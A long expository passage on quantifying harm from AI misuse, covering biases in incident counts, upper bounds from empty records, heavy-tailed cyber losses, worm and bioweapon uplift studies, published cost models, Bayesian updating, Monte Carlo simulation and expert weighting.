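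The listed biases could produce the whole decline in recorded incidents per unit of use. If the true rate had stayed the same, incidents would have grown 19-fold, and the share that was recorded would have had to fall to a fifth of its 2023 level to produce the decline. Smaller errors would be enough in combination. For example, if the usage index overstates growth by a factor of two, the recorded share only has to fall to about two fifths of its 2023 level.

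Both errors are plausible. The amount of text processed has grown partly because newer models write long reasoning before they answer, and because Google runs AI on every search. Incidents may be undercounted because editors and courts can't easily handle 19 times as many cases in two years, and Trout and colleagues suspect that incidents increasingly go unreported as AI becomes routine. Late entries also make the 2025 count too low, though probably not by enough to matter much here. The company figures are biased in the opposite direction because they include harm that the companies prevented and rise when detection improves, so they could hide part of a real decline.

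Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after removing one or two data sources at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The result therefore doesn't depend on any single source, though several sources could still share a bias, such as limited capacity to process cases. The ratio rose sharply in the one version that left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits. That version relies entirely on company data, much of which is missing for 2023, so it is weak evidence of a real increase.

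The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement than the main index, which fell by an average of 56% a year. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%.

Dividing by total use is also the wrong comparison for misuse, because the people exposed to fraud are those criminals can reach, whether or not they use AI. Total use is a sensible measure of exposure to a chatbot's mistakes, since each conversation is another chance for one. About 96% of US adults use the internet, a share that has been stable since 2023, so frauds per reachable adult rise at almost the same rate as total frauds. If ordinary AI use grows 19-fold while frauds committed with AI quadruple, incidents per unit of use fall by about 80%, even though four times as many people lose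 money.

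## Estimating harms that are rare or have never happened

Every correction for unreported crime multiplies the number of recorded events, so the estimate is zero when no events have been recorded. The worst kinds of misuse, such as a cyberattack that costs $100 billion or a deliberately caused epidemic, have few recorded events or none. Analysts can still use an empty record to set an upper limit on how often such an event happens, and they can estimate the parts of an event that has never happened as a whole.

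### What an empty record proves

Suppose attacks of some kind happen independently at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in ten years is then e^(−10r). At a rate of 0.3 a year, or about one attack every three years, that chance is 5%. Any higher rate would make ten years without an attack even less likely, so if none has been seen in that time, 0.3 a year is the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence.

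If no attack has occurred, the 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly rate is roughly three divided by the number of years observed. Ten years without an attack give a limit of 0.3 a year, and a century lowers it to 0.03. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 years takes about 3,000 years without an attack. The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of the rate. If each attack would cost $10 billion, using 0.3 as the frequency would give an expected loss of $3 billion a year, even though no attack had been observed.

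Observing more firms doesn't help much in estimating how often the largest attacks happen. Observing a thousand firms for ten years gives 10,000 firm-years, which lowers the limit to 0.0003 per firm per year, but only if attacks on different firms are independent. For an attack that spreads to all the firms at once, the data still cover only ten years.

The limit fails if conditions changed during the period. If attackers lacked a necessary tool for nine of the ten years, only the last year is evidence about the present, and the limit rises from 0.3 to 3 attacks a year.

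One or two recorded events don't narrow the range of plausible rates much. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI report (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), finds two worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next) since 2009 that damaged data and cost at least $1 billion. They are WannaCry and NotPetya, and the report puts the yearly probability of such a worm at about 13%. But two events in about 16 years are compatible with any rate from 0.015 to 0.45 a year. The two also weren't independent. Both struck in 2017 and used US National Security Agency hacking tools that had leaked shortly before. If we count the leak as the event, there is only one, and the central estimate halves.

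### How one attack outweighs the rest of the record

Russia aimed the NotPetya worm at Ukraine, but it spread worldwide and did about $10 billion of damage by Halstead and Righetti's estimate. That is more than twice the losses that victims of all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2020. The WannaCry worm, which North Korea apparently released to raise money, cost roughly $1 billion to $4 billion. Among the large attacks in a CISA review that were not worms, the theft of US government personnel records cost the most, at $760 million.

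An analyst who averaged the annual damage from such worms from 2009 through 2016 would have found zero. Including 2017 would have raised the average to about $1.2 billion a year, nearly all of it from NotPetya.

Even NotPetya's cost is uncertain. Halstead and Righetti found only one study with a published method. It counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms and another $7.3 billion among businesses further down their supply chains, which together come to about $12 billion in 2026 dollars. This total leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three quarters of the infections. A calculation based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost GDP gives only $2.6 billion.

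The Pareto distribution is a common model for losses with a few enormous values. It gives the probability that a loss exceeds some amount x:

P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and α sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A lower α means a heavier tail. For a hypothetical type of attack with a minimum loss of $1 million and an α of 1.2, the median loss is $1.8 million, but the mean is α × m ÷ (α − 1), or $6 million.

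| Size of loss | Share of attacks | Share of expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Over $10 million | 6.3% | 63% |
| Over $100 million | 0.4% | 40% |
| Over $1 billion | 0.025% | 25% |

A record of 100 such attacks has a 67% chance of containing no loss above $100 million. In that case, its average loss will be about $3.6 million, 40% below the true mean. A few records will contain a very large loss and overstate the mean. The errors therefore balance out over many records, but an analyst has only one record to work from.

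If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of past losses tends to keep rising as the record gets longer. Real losses can't exceed the world's wealth, so the true mean is finite, but the estimate depends on the ceiling the analyst chooses, and past losses don't show which ceiling is right. With an α of 0.8 and the same minimum, capping losses at $100 billion gives a mean of $46 million, and capping them at $10 trillion gives $122 million.

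Even in ordinary insurance claims, a few large losses can make up much of the total cost. In one NetDiligence group of 508 claims, the two largest accounted for about a fifth of it. Losses from worms should have a heavier tail, because every infected machine can infect others. WannaCry infections doubled about every 1.2 hours at first. At that pace, 12 more hours would multiply infections about a thousandfold, although a worm slows down as it runs out of vulnerable machines and defenders respond.

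### Data from before a jump in capability

The history of worms also shows that a long-run average can be a poor estimate of the present rate. Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023. Thirteen came from 1999 to 2004, many of them apparently the work of individuals, and only four came later, after email filters and automatic updates had made worms much harder to spread. The average over the whole period, about 0.65 a year, is far too low for the early years and far too high for the later ones.

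AI could reverse that change. Verizon's 2026 breach data end in October 2025, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos the following April. Given the same set of browser flaws, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. Verizon's figures are therefore useful as a baseline from before Mythos, but they can't be used to set an upper limit on what attackers can do with a model like it. The record since then is too short to help, because eight months without a major worm would only rule out a rate above about 4.5 a year.

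The announcement date may not be the right place to split the record. Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations, so attackers' abilities may have changed less in April than the best model's did. Conditions would change more sharply if anyone could download an equally capable model without safeguards.

Most misuse repeats known methods, which is a good reply to the claim that old incidents mislead. Verizon's study of banned Claude accounts found few uncommon techniques, and Google's chief threat analyst likewise pointed to speed and scale, not new methods. For fraud and ordinary break-ins, this is a strong reason to keep using old data to estimate which methods work and how much harm a typical success causes.

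The reply is weaker for the largest attacks. WannaCry and NotPetya did exceptional damage by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. An analyst who knows the method still doesn't know how many people will be able to use it or how far the effects will spread. These are the quantities that AI is most likely to change, so analysts need to estimate them afresh even where the rest of the old record still applies.

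### Splitting a worm attack into steps

Halstead and Righetti make such an estimate for worm attacks by considering capability, willingness and damage separately. For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, they estimate the probability that the class could build a data-damaging worm within a year, and the probability that at least one member would be willing to release it. Multiplying the two gives the probability of an attack by that class. They then combine the classes to get the probability of at least one attack. For example, two classes with probabilities of 10% and 20% give a combined probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Multiplying the combined probability by the damage gives the expected loss from the first attack of the year. The model excludes later attacks because the first could lead to better defences or inspire imitators.

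They think the bottleneck is an "elite exploit", which works against more than ten million systems and needs no action by the victim. They give an individual professional hacker almost no chance of developing one unaided, and a 1–20% chance of completing the rest of the worm if given one. They think the most capable states can almost certainly do both.

The 2017 leak supports this view, because two states released major worms within months of getting the tools. But hobbyists and criminal groups could download the same tools and launched no major worm with them. Halstead and Righetti suggest that users had installed the patch before less skilled attackers were ready to launch a worm, and that criminal groups may not have wanted to launch one. Alternatively, the remaining steps may be harder than the model assumes, in which case AI help with exploits alone would add less risk.

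Researchers surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about a scenario in which an AI model enables a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In the scenario, anyone could download the model, which would have no safeguards. The questions concerned 2026, and the baseline assumed no further improvement in AI.

| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
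|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, baseline | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same chance in the AI scenario | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage in the AI scenario | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The 41% applies only if the scenario has come true, so it is not a forecast for 2026. The sample was small, with 13 superforecasters and eight experts, two of whom completed only a shorter version.

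Halstead and Righetti themselves find the baseline damage figures implausible, since the historical record implies roughly $1 billion a year. The heavy tail in the answers explains much of the gap. The median expert gave a 20% probability to damage between $100 million and $1 billion, and 0.095% to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Using the bottom of each range, the first adds $20 million to expected damage and the second adds $950 million. The expected damage therefore depends mostly on tiny probabilities that nobody can check. Between these two ranges, the probability falls by a factor of about 3.8 for every tenfold rise in damage, which corresponds to an α of about 0.6. With an α that low, the mean is infinite unless damage has a ceiling.

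The ratios are easier to defend than the dollar amounts. Expected damage rises about 4.5-fold in the experts' answers and 3.3-fold in the superforecasters'. Applying these ratios to the historical $1 billion a year gives $2.3 billion to $3.5 billion of extra damage a year. The step-by-step model gives $1 billion to $10 billion. These estimates support an extra cost of billions a year in this scenario better than the tens of billions implied by the direct answers.

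Even that could be too low, because the model has no separate figure for the number of attackers. Halstead and Righetti put the number of individual professional hackers at between 10,000 and 100,000. Suppose 100 of them are willing to release a worm and each has a 5% chance of succeeding. The model multiplies 5% by the near certainty that someone is willing, and gets about 5%. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. The model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone in a class is equally capable, but its creators say that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better. The model also leaves out the benefits of AI to defenders, which biases the estimate upward.

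The survey also shows that judgements can go out of date quickly. It ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Mythos. The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level of ability in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report's summary and main text differ by a year). Halstead and Righetti now call these dates conservative. They think a freely downloadable model as strong as Mythos, without safeguards, might already qualify.

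### Why there is no comparable figure for biology

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues calculate expected harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks but decline to do so for biological attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is no usable record of how many are attempted, how often they succeed or how much harm each success causes. Experts can estimate each of these, but no later outcomes could show whether the estimates were right. A record with no attacks is little help, since even 30 years without one would only rule out a rate above 10% a year.

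Splitting a rare event into stages still leaves its probability hard to estimate. If an attack requires every stage to succeed, the overall probability is the product of the stage probabilities. When a stage already has a 50% chance of success, an AI system's help with that stage can at most double the overall probability, however well the system performs in a test of it. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, while Anterola and colleagues think the main obstacles for attackers are physical work and practical skill. Some stages can also be completed by more than one route, and a model that includes only one would understate the risk. For example, two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one works.

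They conclude that no existing test covers the whole process, has been validated by outsiders and is still hard enough to distinguish between the best models. Setting a threshold would first require expert estimates of how much AI helps at the stages that now stop attackers. Declining to give a number seems right, because the middle half of the estimates for a human-caused outbreak in Parry and colleagues' survey spanned a factor of 200, and Mengesha and colleagues would abstain at a factor of 100.

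### What trials with novices measure

A randomised trial can measure AI's effect on one part of the process without waiting for an attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of Active Site's trial with 153 novices, in which access to AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed the core tasks. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the AI models' safety classifiers were switched off.

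The detailed results suggest that AI helped more than the headline result does. The core task with the most successes was growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pools all five tasks estimates a 1.4-fold effect on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.6). Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better used as a starting value for further work than as a finding.

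The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so it didn't measure whether novices could obtain either. It also didn't test anything an attacker would have to do after the laboratory work, or what a team or a trained biologist could do with AI. Most participants were undergraduates with no harmful aim, and eight weeks is a short time for a determined attacker. The trial therefore doesn't justify multiplying the whole risk of an attack by 1.4.

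*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based study, found a much larger effect with AI models of about the same generation. It gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, and those with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better still, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Accuracy on written problems and success in a laboratory are different measures, but the gap between 4.2 and 1.4 suggests that much of the help with written problems did not carry over to practical work.

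One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach, and another is that the AI gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations from the original trial. In one task, participants had to make a choice on the computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded. The notebooks show that only 29 had used a combination that could work, which raises the success rate in the practical part to 41%.

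If better advice had led all 60 people who reached this choice to choose correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found. They did not repeat the trial with new participants, but their analysis is a good reason not to apply the trial's result to current models.

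The obvious remedy is to repeat the trial. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new one every six months, but warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. Analysts would also have to convert even a clear result into a change in risk. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would correspond to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. It makes sense for risk to rise less than laboratory success if the other stages of causing an outbreak remain difficult.

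### Near misses and blocked attempts

Attacks that nearly caused a catastrophe can add evidence when actual catastrophes are too few. WannaCry contained a switch that let a security researcher halt most of the damage after about seven hours. The security firm Kryptos Logic estimated that the switch prevented at least 14 million infections and reinfections. That many infections would have cost $36 billion at about $2,600 per machine, the cost in a set of scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's. They would have cost about $240 billion at NotPetya's estimated $17,000 per machine.

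Both figures assume that damage grows in proportion to infections, but a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $100 billion in damage for worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Because defences have improved since then, they use a rough range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm released today.

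Suppose there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would have found WannaCry's kill switch in time, and that the attack would then have cost $100 billion. Its expected damage would be about $34 billion, over three times NotPetya's actual damage, even though WannaCry's recorded damage was around $1 billion. The one-in-three chance is invented, and any real estimate would also be a judgement. Analysts also notice lucky escapes more readily than attacks that luck made worse. NotPetya's spread beyond Ukraine was partly an accident, so its expected damage may have been lower than its actual damage.

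Attempts that a provider or the police stop are more common than completed ones, but each provides less evidence about the final harm. If a provider blocks 40 serious requests for help with a biological attack in a year, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to an attack, the expected number of attacks prevented is 0.04. If the chance was one in 100,000, it is 0.0004. Counting the requests more accurately can't narrow this hundredfold range, because the uncertainty is about what the people making them would have done if they hadn't been blocked.

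Counts of blocked requests will include those from curious people and researchers, and they have the same gaps as providers' other abuse records. Blocked attempts are most useful when investigators record how far each person got and what stopped them. If several people had obtained materials and failed only at a step where AI now gives good advice, that would be a stronger warning than thousands of blocked requests.

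## Combining records and judgement into one estimate

Records can supply some of the inputs to an estimate of harm from AI misuse, and experts have to supply the rest. Two published models of AI-enabled cyberattacks use both, but take opposite approaches. SaferAI built nine attack scenarios up from their parts, while Anterola and colleagues started with the worldwide cost of cybercrime and divided it among types of attack. Both models rely on more judgement than is apparent from their results.

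### SaferAI's nine models

SaferAI's method has six steps. The table shows where the inputs came from when Murray and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks in 2025.

| Step | Records | Human judgement | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Which attacks have been common | Four experts helped revise the list | |
| 2. Split each scenario into factors | A public catalogue of attackers' tactics | SaferAI decided which steps were essential | |
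| 3. Estimate the baseline | Statistics from police, agencies and security firms | SaferAI filled the gaps, and one expert reviewed each model | |
| 4. Choose a measure of AI ability | Benchmark results | One expert checked part of a difficulty ranking | Ranked the tasks of one benchmark |
| 5. Estimate each factor with AI | | Nine experts, for one model | Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight |
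| 6. Combine the factors | Calculation only | Calculation only | Calculation only |

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios range from phishing by hobbyists to spying on governments by top state agencies. SaferAI uses the factors in the expected-harm formula, but splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker. It calculates the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of the essential steps, each estimated assuming the previous step worked.

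The baseline in step 3 mixes records and assumptions even within a single number. For ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees, SaferAI estimated the number of criminal groups as follows, where "affiliates" are criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware they get from a larger gang.

| Who is counted | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight ransomware gangs | 700 | Assumption, guided by one gang's 190 or so |
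| Groups of about ten people | 200 | Assumption (a third, rounded down) |
| Those that attack firms of this size | 80 | Assumption (40%), guided by data on victims |
| Those that both lock and steal data | 32 | One published figure (40%) |
| Those that get in through a software flaw | about 10 | One published figure (29%) |

SaferAI could have used other figures. Several of its sources found stolen data in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, and using 83% instead of 40% would roughly double the number of groups. The 29% is a share of attacks, but SaferAI applied it to groups, even though one group can use several ways in. SaferAI's range of one to 40 groups doesn't account for uncertainty about the number of affiliates, because both ends assume 700.

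An expert then reviewed the finished baseline. SaferAI acknowledges that seeing the numbers may have biased the reviewer towards them, so the reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence than a separate estimate would have been.

For step 4, SaferAI considered more than 20 benchmarks and chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so language models ranked its tasks. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI system deceives people. Cybench also no longer distinguishes between the best models, which solve about 93% of its tasks, according to Anterola and colleagues.

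Step 5 relied mostly on language models. One human expert checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers for implausible ones. Ransomware against smaller firms is the only case where the model's estimates can be compared with human ones, and the totals there could differ more than tenfold.

Seven of the nine risk models showed more expected harm with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. At least six of those results depend on estimates by the language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had also set the Cybench score that defined the best AI of the time, so it was in effect estimating its own usefulness to criminals. The largest increase was for phishing by hobbyists, which depends on the skill that neither benchmark tests.

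Expected harm fell in the other two models, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The language model's stated reason was that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that it gave much narrower ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average by itself. For quantities, SaferAI used a distribution whose mean is:

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

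Suppose the baseline damage per attack has a best guess of $10 million, a range of $1 million to $100 million, and a mean of $23.5 million. An estimator who thinks AI makes attacks worse might raise the best guess to $12 million but give a range of only $6 million to $18 million. The mean would then be $12 million, so the estimate of expected damage would fall by about half.

Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with ranking risks and judging the direction of change. Even the direction seems unreliable where the width of a range can reverse it. The estimates also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't respond, both of which probably push the estimates up.

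### Dividing up a worldwide total

Anterola and colleagues took GovAI's baseline of $500 billion a year and split it among ten types of attack. For each type they chose a number of attempts, a success rate and a cost per success, so that the ten products add up to $500 billion. For example, they assumed 80 million attempts at phishing for passwords, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. GovAI based the $500 billion on data and some necessary guesses, but the split among types is not based on data. Raising the estimated harm from one type means lowering another to keep the total the same.

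The harm due to AI comes from extra attempts. For phishing, Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of these succeed:

80 million × 20% × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The estimated harm from all ten types adds up to $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public online service. Only one of the success rates comes from a test. In a simulated corporate network, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, so Anterola and colleagues used 60% for ransomware and data theft at large firms. The other success rates, the extra attempts and the multipliers for different kinds of access are their own assumptions.

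| Changed assumption | AI-enabled harm per year |
|---|---|
| None (central estimate) | $67.9 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| AI completes the test attack in two of ten attempts | $55.9 billion |
| AI never completes the test attack | $49.9 billion |
| Defenders' AI cancels half of the harm from less skilled attackers | $43.1 billion |
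| Defenders' AI cancels all of that harm | $18.3 billion |
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Only vetted customers can use the model | $0.3 billion |

The test result has little effect on the estimate. A model that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion, because 73% of the central estimate comes from less skilled attackers, who mostly use phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware. That part depends on the assumption that AI adds 10% to 20% more attempts, for which Anterola and colleagues give no source.

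The access multipliers matter far more. Restricting the model to vetted customers cuts the estimated harm by more than 99%, because Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting leaves between 0.1% and 9% of the exposure, depending on the attacker's skill. They describe these multipliers as targets for an audit, and nobody has measured them. They calculate that a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the harm below $1 billion a year.

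The estimate also assumes that AI improves only the extra attempts, while existing attackers keep their old success rate. But the scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed were already using AI. Applying the higher success rates to existing attempts as well would add about $96 billion, bringing the total to roughly $164 billion. A fifth of GovAI's $500 billion is spending on defence, which wouldn't rise automatically with each successful attack. Leaving it out would lower the central estimate to about $54 billion.

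The 60% is also hard to reconcile with another number in the same paper. Multiplying SaferAI's probabilities for each step of a ransomware attack gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues present this as a second estimate of the same success rate and do not resolve the sevenfold gap. But SaferAI's probabilities seem to be its baseline values for attackers without AI. If so, 8.4% is better compared with the 50% that Anterola and colleagues assume for attacks on large firms without AI, which is still about six times as high.

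The conclusion Anterola and colleagues defend most firmly is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in losses, whichever baseline is right. This depends very little on the model, since even a tiny percentage rise in losses would exceed that amount. They point out that it also doesn't show that any single incident would reach California's threshold.

### Updating a judgement with an incomplete record

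Both models use one number for each input, chosen by combining records and judgement. Bayesian updating instead starts with a distribution, called the prior, that expresses the judgement, and adjusts it by a fixed rule when records arrive.

Suppose experts think that a certain kind of attack happens about four times a year but are very unsure. A gamma distribution, which covers all positive rates, can express this. Its mean is its shape parameter divided by its rate parameter, so a shape of 2 and a rate of 0.5 give a mean of 4 attacks a year. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 0.5 to 11 attacks a year. The experts' opinion then carries as much weight as two attacks seen in half a year of complete records.

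Investigators then record three attacks in two years. If they detect 30% of attacks, two years of their records are worth 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 years of complete records. The update adds the recorded attacks to the shape and the effective years to the rate:

- new shape: 2 + 3 = 5
- new rate: 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1
- new mean: 5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 4.5 attacks a year

Investigators recorded three attacks in two years, or 1.5 a year. If they detect 30% of attacks, that suggests a true rate of about five a year. This is higher than the experts' estimate of four, so the mean rises to between four and five. The middle 95% of the new distribution runs from 1.5 to 9.3 attacks a year.

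An analyst who forgot about missed attacks would add the full two years. The mean would then be 5 ÷ 2.5 = 2.0 a year, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 4.1. This estimate is less than half the correct one and looks more certain.

A longer record would make this mistake worse. After 20 years with 30 recorded attacks, the correct calculation gives 32 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 4.9 a year, while the careless one gives 32 ÷ 20.5 ≈ 1.6 with an even narrower range. Nobody can correct the error from the count alone, because a few attacks with good detection can produce the same record as many with poor detection.

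The detection rate therefore needs separate evidence, such as a victim survey or a second list of attacks. If the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, the new mean could range from 5.6 down to 3.3. The calculation also assumes that investigators detect each attack independently. If they detect either all the attacks in a campaign or none of them, three recorded attacks may provide only as much evidence as one.

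### Carrying the uncertainty through the formula

Expected harm is the updated number of attacks multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm per success. Monte Carlo simulation combines the uncertainty in all three factors. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. One draw might be six attacks a year, a 10% chance of success and $12 million in harm per success, which gives $7.2 million a year. The collected results show how likely different levels of harm are.

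The example below uses the updated distribution for attacks and invented ones for the other two factors. The distribution for harm is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of harm follows a bell curve.

| | Mean | Middle 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 4.5 | 1.8 to 8.3 |
| Probability of success | 20% | 4% to 43% |
| Average harm per success | $8.2 million | $1 million to $26 million |
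| Expected harm per year | $7.5 million | about $0.35 million to $27 million |

Multiplying the three low ends gives about $70,000, and multiplying the three high ends gives about $93 million. That range is too wide, because the three factors are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. The median result is about $3.4 million, less than half the mean, so someone who reports a single "best guess" should say whether it is the median or the mean.

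The result describes uncertainty about the yearly average, but the harm in any given year can differ from that average. With 4.5 attacks a year and a 20% success rate, nearly half of all years would have no successful attack. A bank deciding how much cash to hold needs a second simulation that also draws the number of successful attacks in each year and a separate loss for each one.

Drawing each factor separately assumes that the factors are unrelated, which is often wrong for experts' answers. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts with a 10% success rate, which gives 10 successes, and another expects 10 attempts with a 1% success rate, which gives 0.1. The average of their forecasts is about five successes. If attempts and success rates are drawn separately, one expert's attempts can be paired with the other's success rate, and the average drops to about three. SaferAI avoids this by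 picking an expert at random for each draw and using that expert's answers for every factor.

Murray and colleagues designed their method to support statements such as "there is a 90% chance that a model with a given benchmark score adds more than $1 billion in yearly damage." Anterola and colleagues use the same basic formula but haven't yet run a simulation, so their $67.9 billion estimate has no probability range.

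### Weighting experts by known answers

SaferAI gave its nine experts equal weight. The main alternative is Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The analyst knows the answers, or will learn them during the study, but the experts don't. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes the test questions as closely related to those the study is meant to answer. For misuse, one could ask how many flaws CISA added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026 (82).

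For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest value about once, between the lowest and middle values about nine times, between the middle and highest values about nine times, and above the highest value about once. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

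| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

Half of the true answers fell outside Expert B's ranges, when only a tenth should have. Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Information scores vary much less than calibration scores. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which covers the World Health Organization's use of the method for foodborne disease, calls a twofold difference in information scores "very noticeable". Even if Expert B's information score were twice Expert A's, A would get about 2,000 times B's weight.

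The reason to test experts is that many of them are badly calibrated. In 45 published studies, 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05 (Calleo, 2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*). Equal weighting gives their estimates as much weight as those of the few who did well.

Researchers dispute whether the weights improve the answers to the real questions. Cooke and Goossens compared their method with equal weights and with the best expert alone across 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis (2022)* objects that they judged the results using the same questions and the same two scores that had set the weights. This favours Cooke's method and doesn't show how well it works on new questions.

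Critics also doubt that a short test can tell experts apart. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF (2020)* cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten questions are too few and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The median study in Calleo's collection used ten questions. In most of the health economics studies reviewed in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, researchers saw too little justification for unequal weights.

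Related questions make a test even less informative. Calleo examined a 21-question study of political violence in which many questions covered the same kind of event in different regions. A worldwide surge in violence would have made many of an expert's answers wrong at once. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions carried as much information as about 11 independent ones, though the figure ranges from eight to 15 depending on how one models the connection between them. Questions about last year's ransomware, email fraud and investment fraud would have the same problem.

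In the same study, all 15 experts scored below 0.001, yet Cooke's method gave one of them 98% of the weight. The method usually drops experts who score below a cut-off, which is chosen so that the combined answer scores best on the test questions. This tends to leave only one or two experts. In Calleo's simulations, dropping experts this way did little or no better on new questions than weighting all experts equally. Keeping every expert and weighting them by score reduced the prediction error by 13% to 19%.

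The experts were simulated, so the gain may differ in size with real ones. Still, the results support using test questions without the cut-off. A study of AI misuse could report two totals, one with equal weights and one with performance-based weights. If the totals are close, the choice of weights doesn't affect the decision. If they are far apart, readers should know that the result depends on one or two people.

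### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by checking where each input came from. Anterola and colleagues make this easy with a table that separates inputs based on outside data from their own assumptions and lists the evidence that could replace each assumption. The source also has to measure the same thing as the input. For example, SaferAI's baseline of 200 attempts a year per ransomware group, multiplied by its 8.4% success rate, gives about 17 successful attacks a year, while the records it cites suggest three to six victims per group. If an attack counts as successful only when the victim pays, which about 30% do, the result falls to about five and fits the records. The reviewer therefore needs to know which definition of success applies. If an input has no defensible source or range, that is a reason not to give a total.

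The same evidence may enter an estimate twice. If the experts in the Bayesian example had already heard about the three attacks when they gave their prior, the update would count those attacks again. Using the same two-year record twice would move the mean only from 4.5 to 4.7, but would narrow the 95% range from 1.5–9.3 to 2.0–8.5 without any new information. Harm can be double-counted too. One criminal may steal a password by phishing and another may use it for ransomware. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they add up such attacks as if they were separate.

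Estimates that share sources also can't confirm each other. Anterola and colleagues take their total from GovAI and their step probabilities from SaferAI, so a similar result from either organisation would only weakly support their estimate.

Next, the reviewer can change one input at a time to see which affects the result most. In the Monte Carlo example, harm per success accounts for about 57% of the uncertainty (measured by the variance of the logarithms), the success rate for 31% and the number of attacks for 13%. Insurance data on harm per success would therefore improve that estimate more than a better count of attacks.

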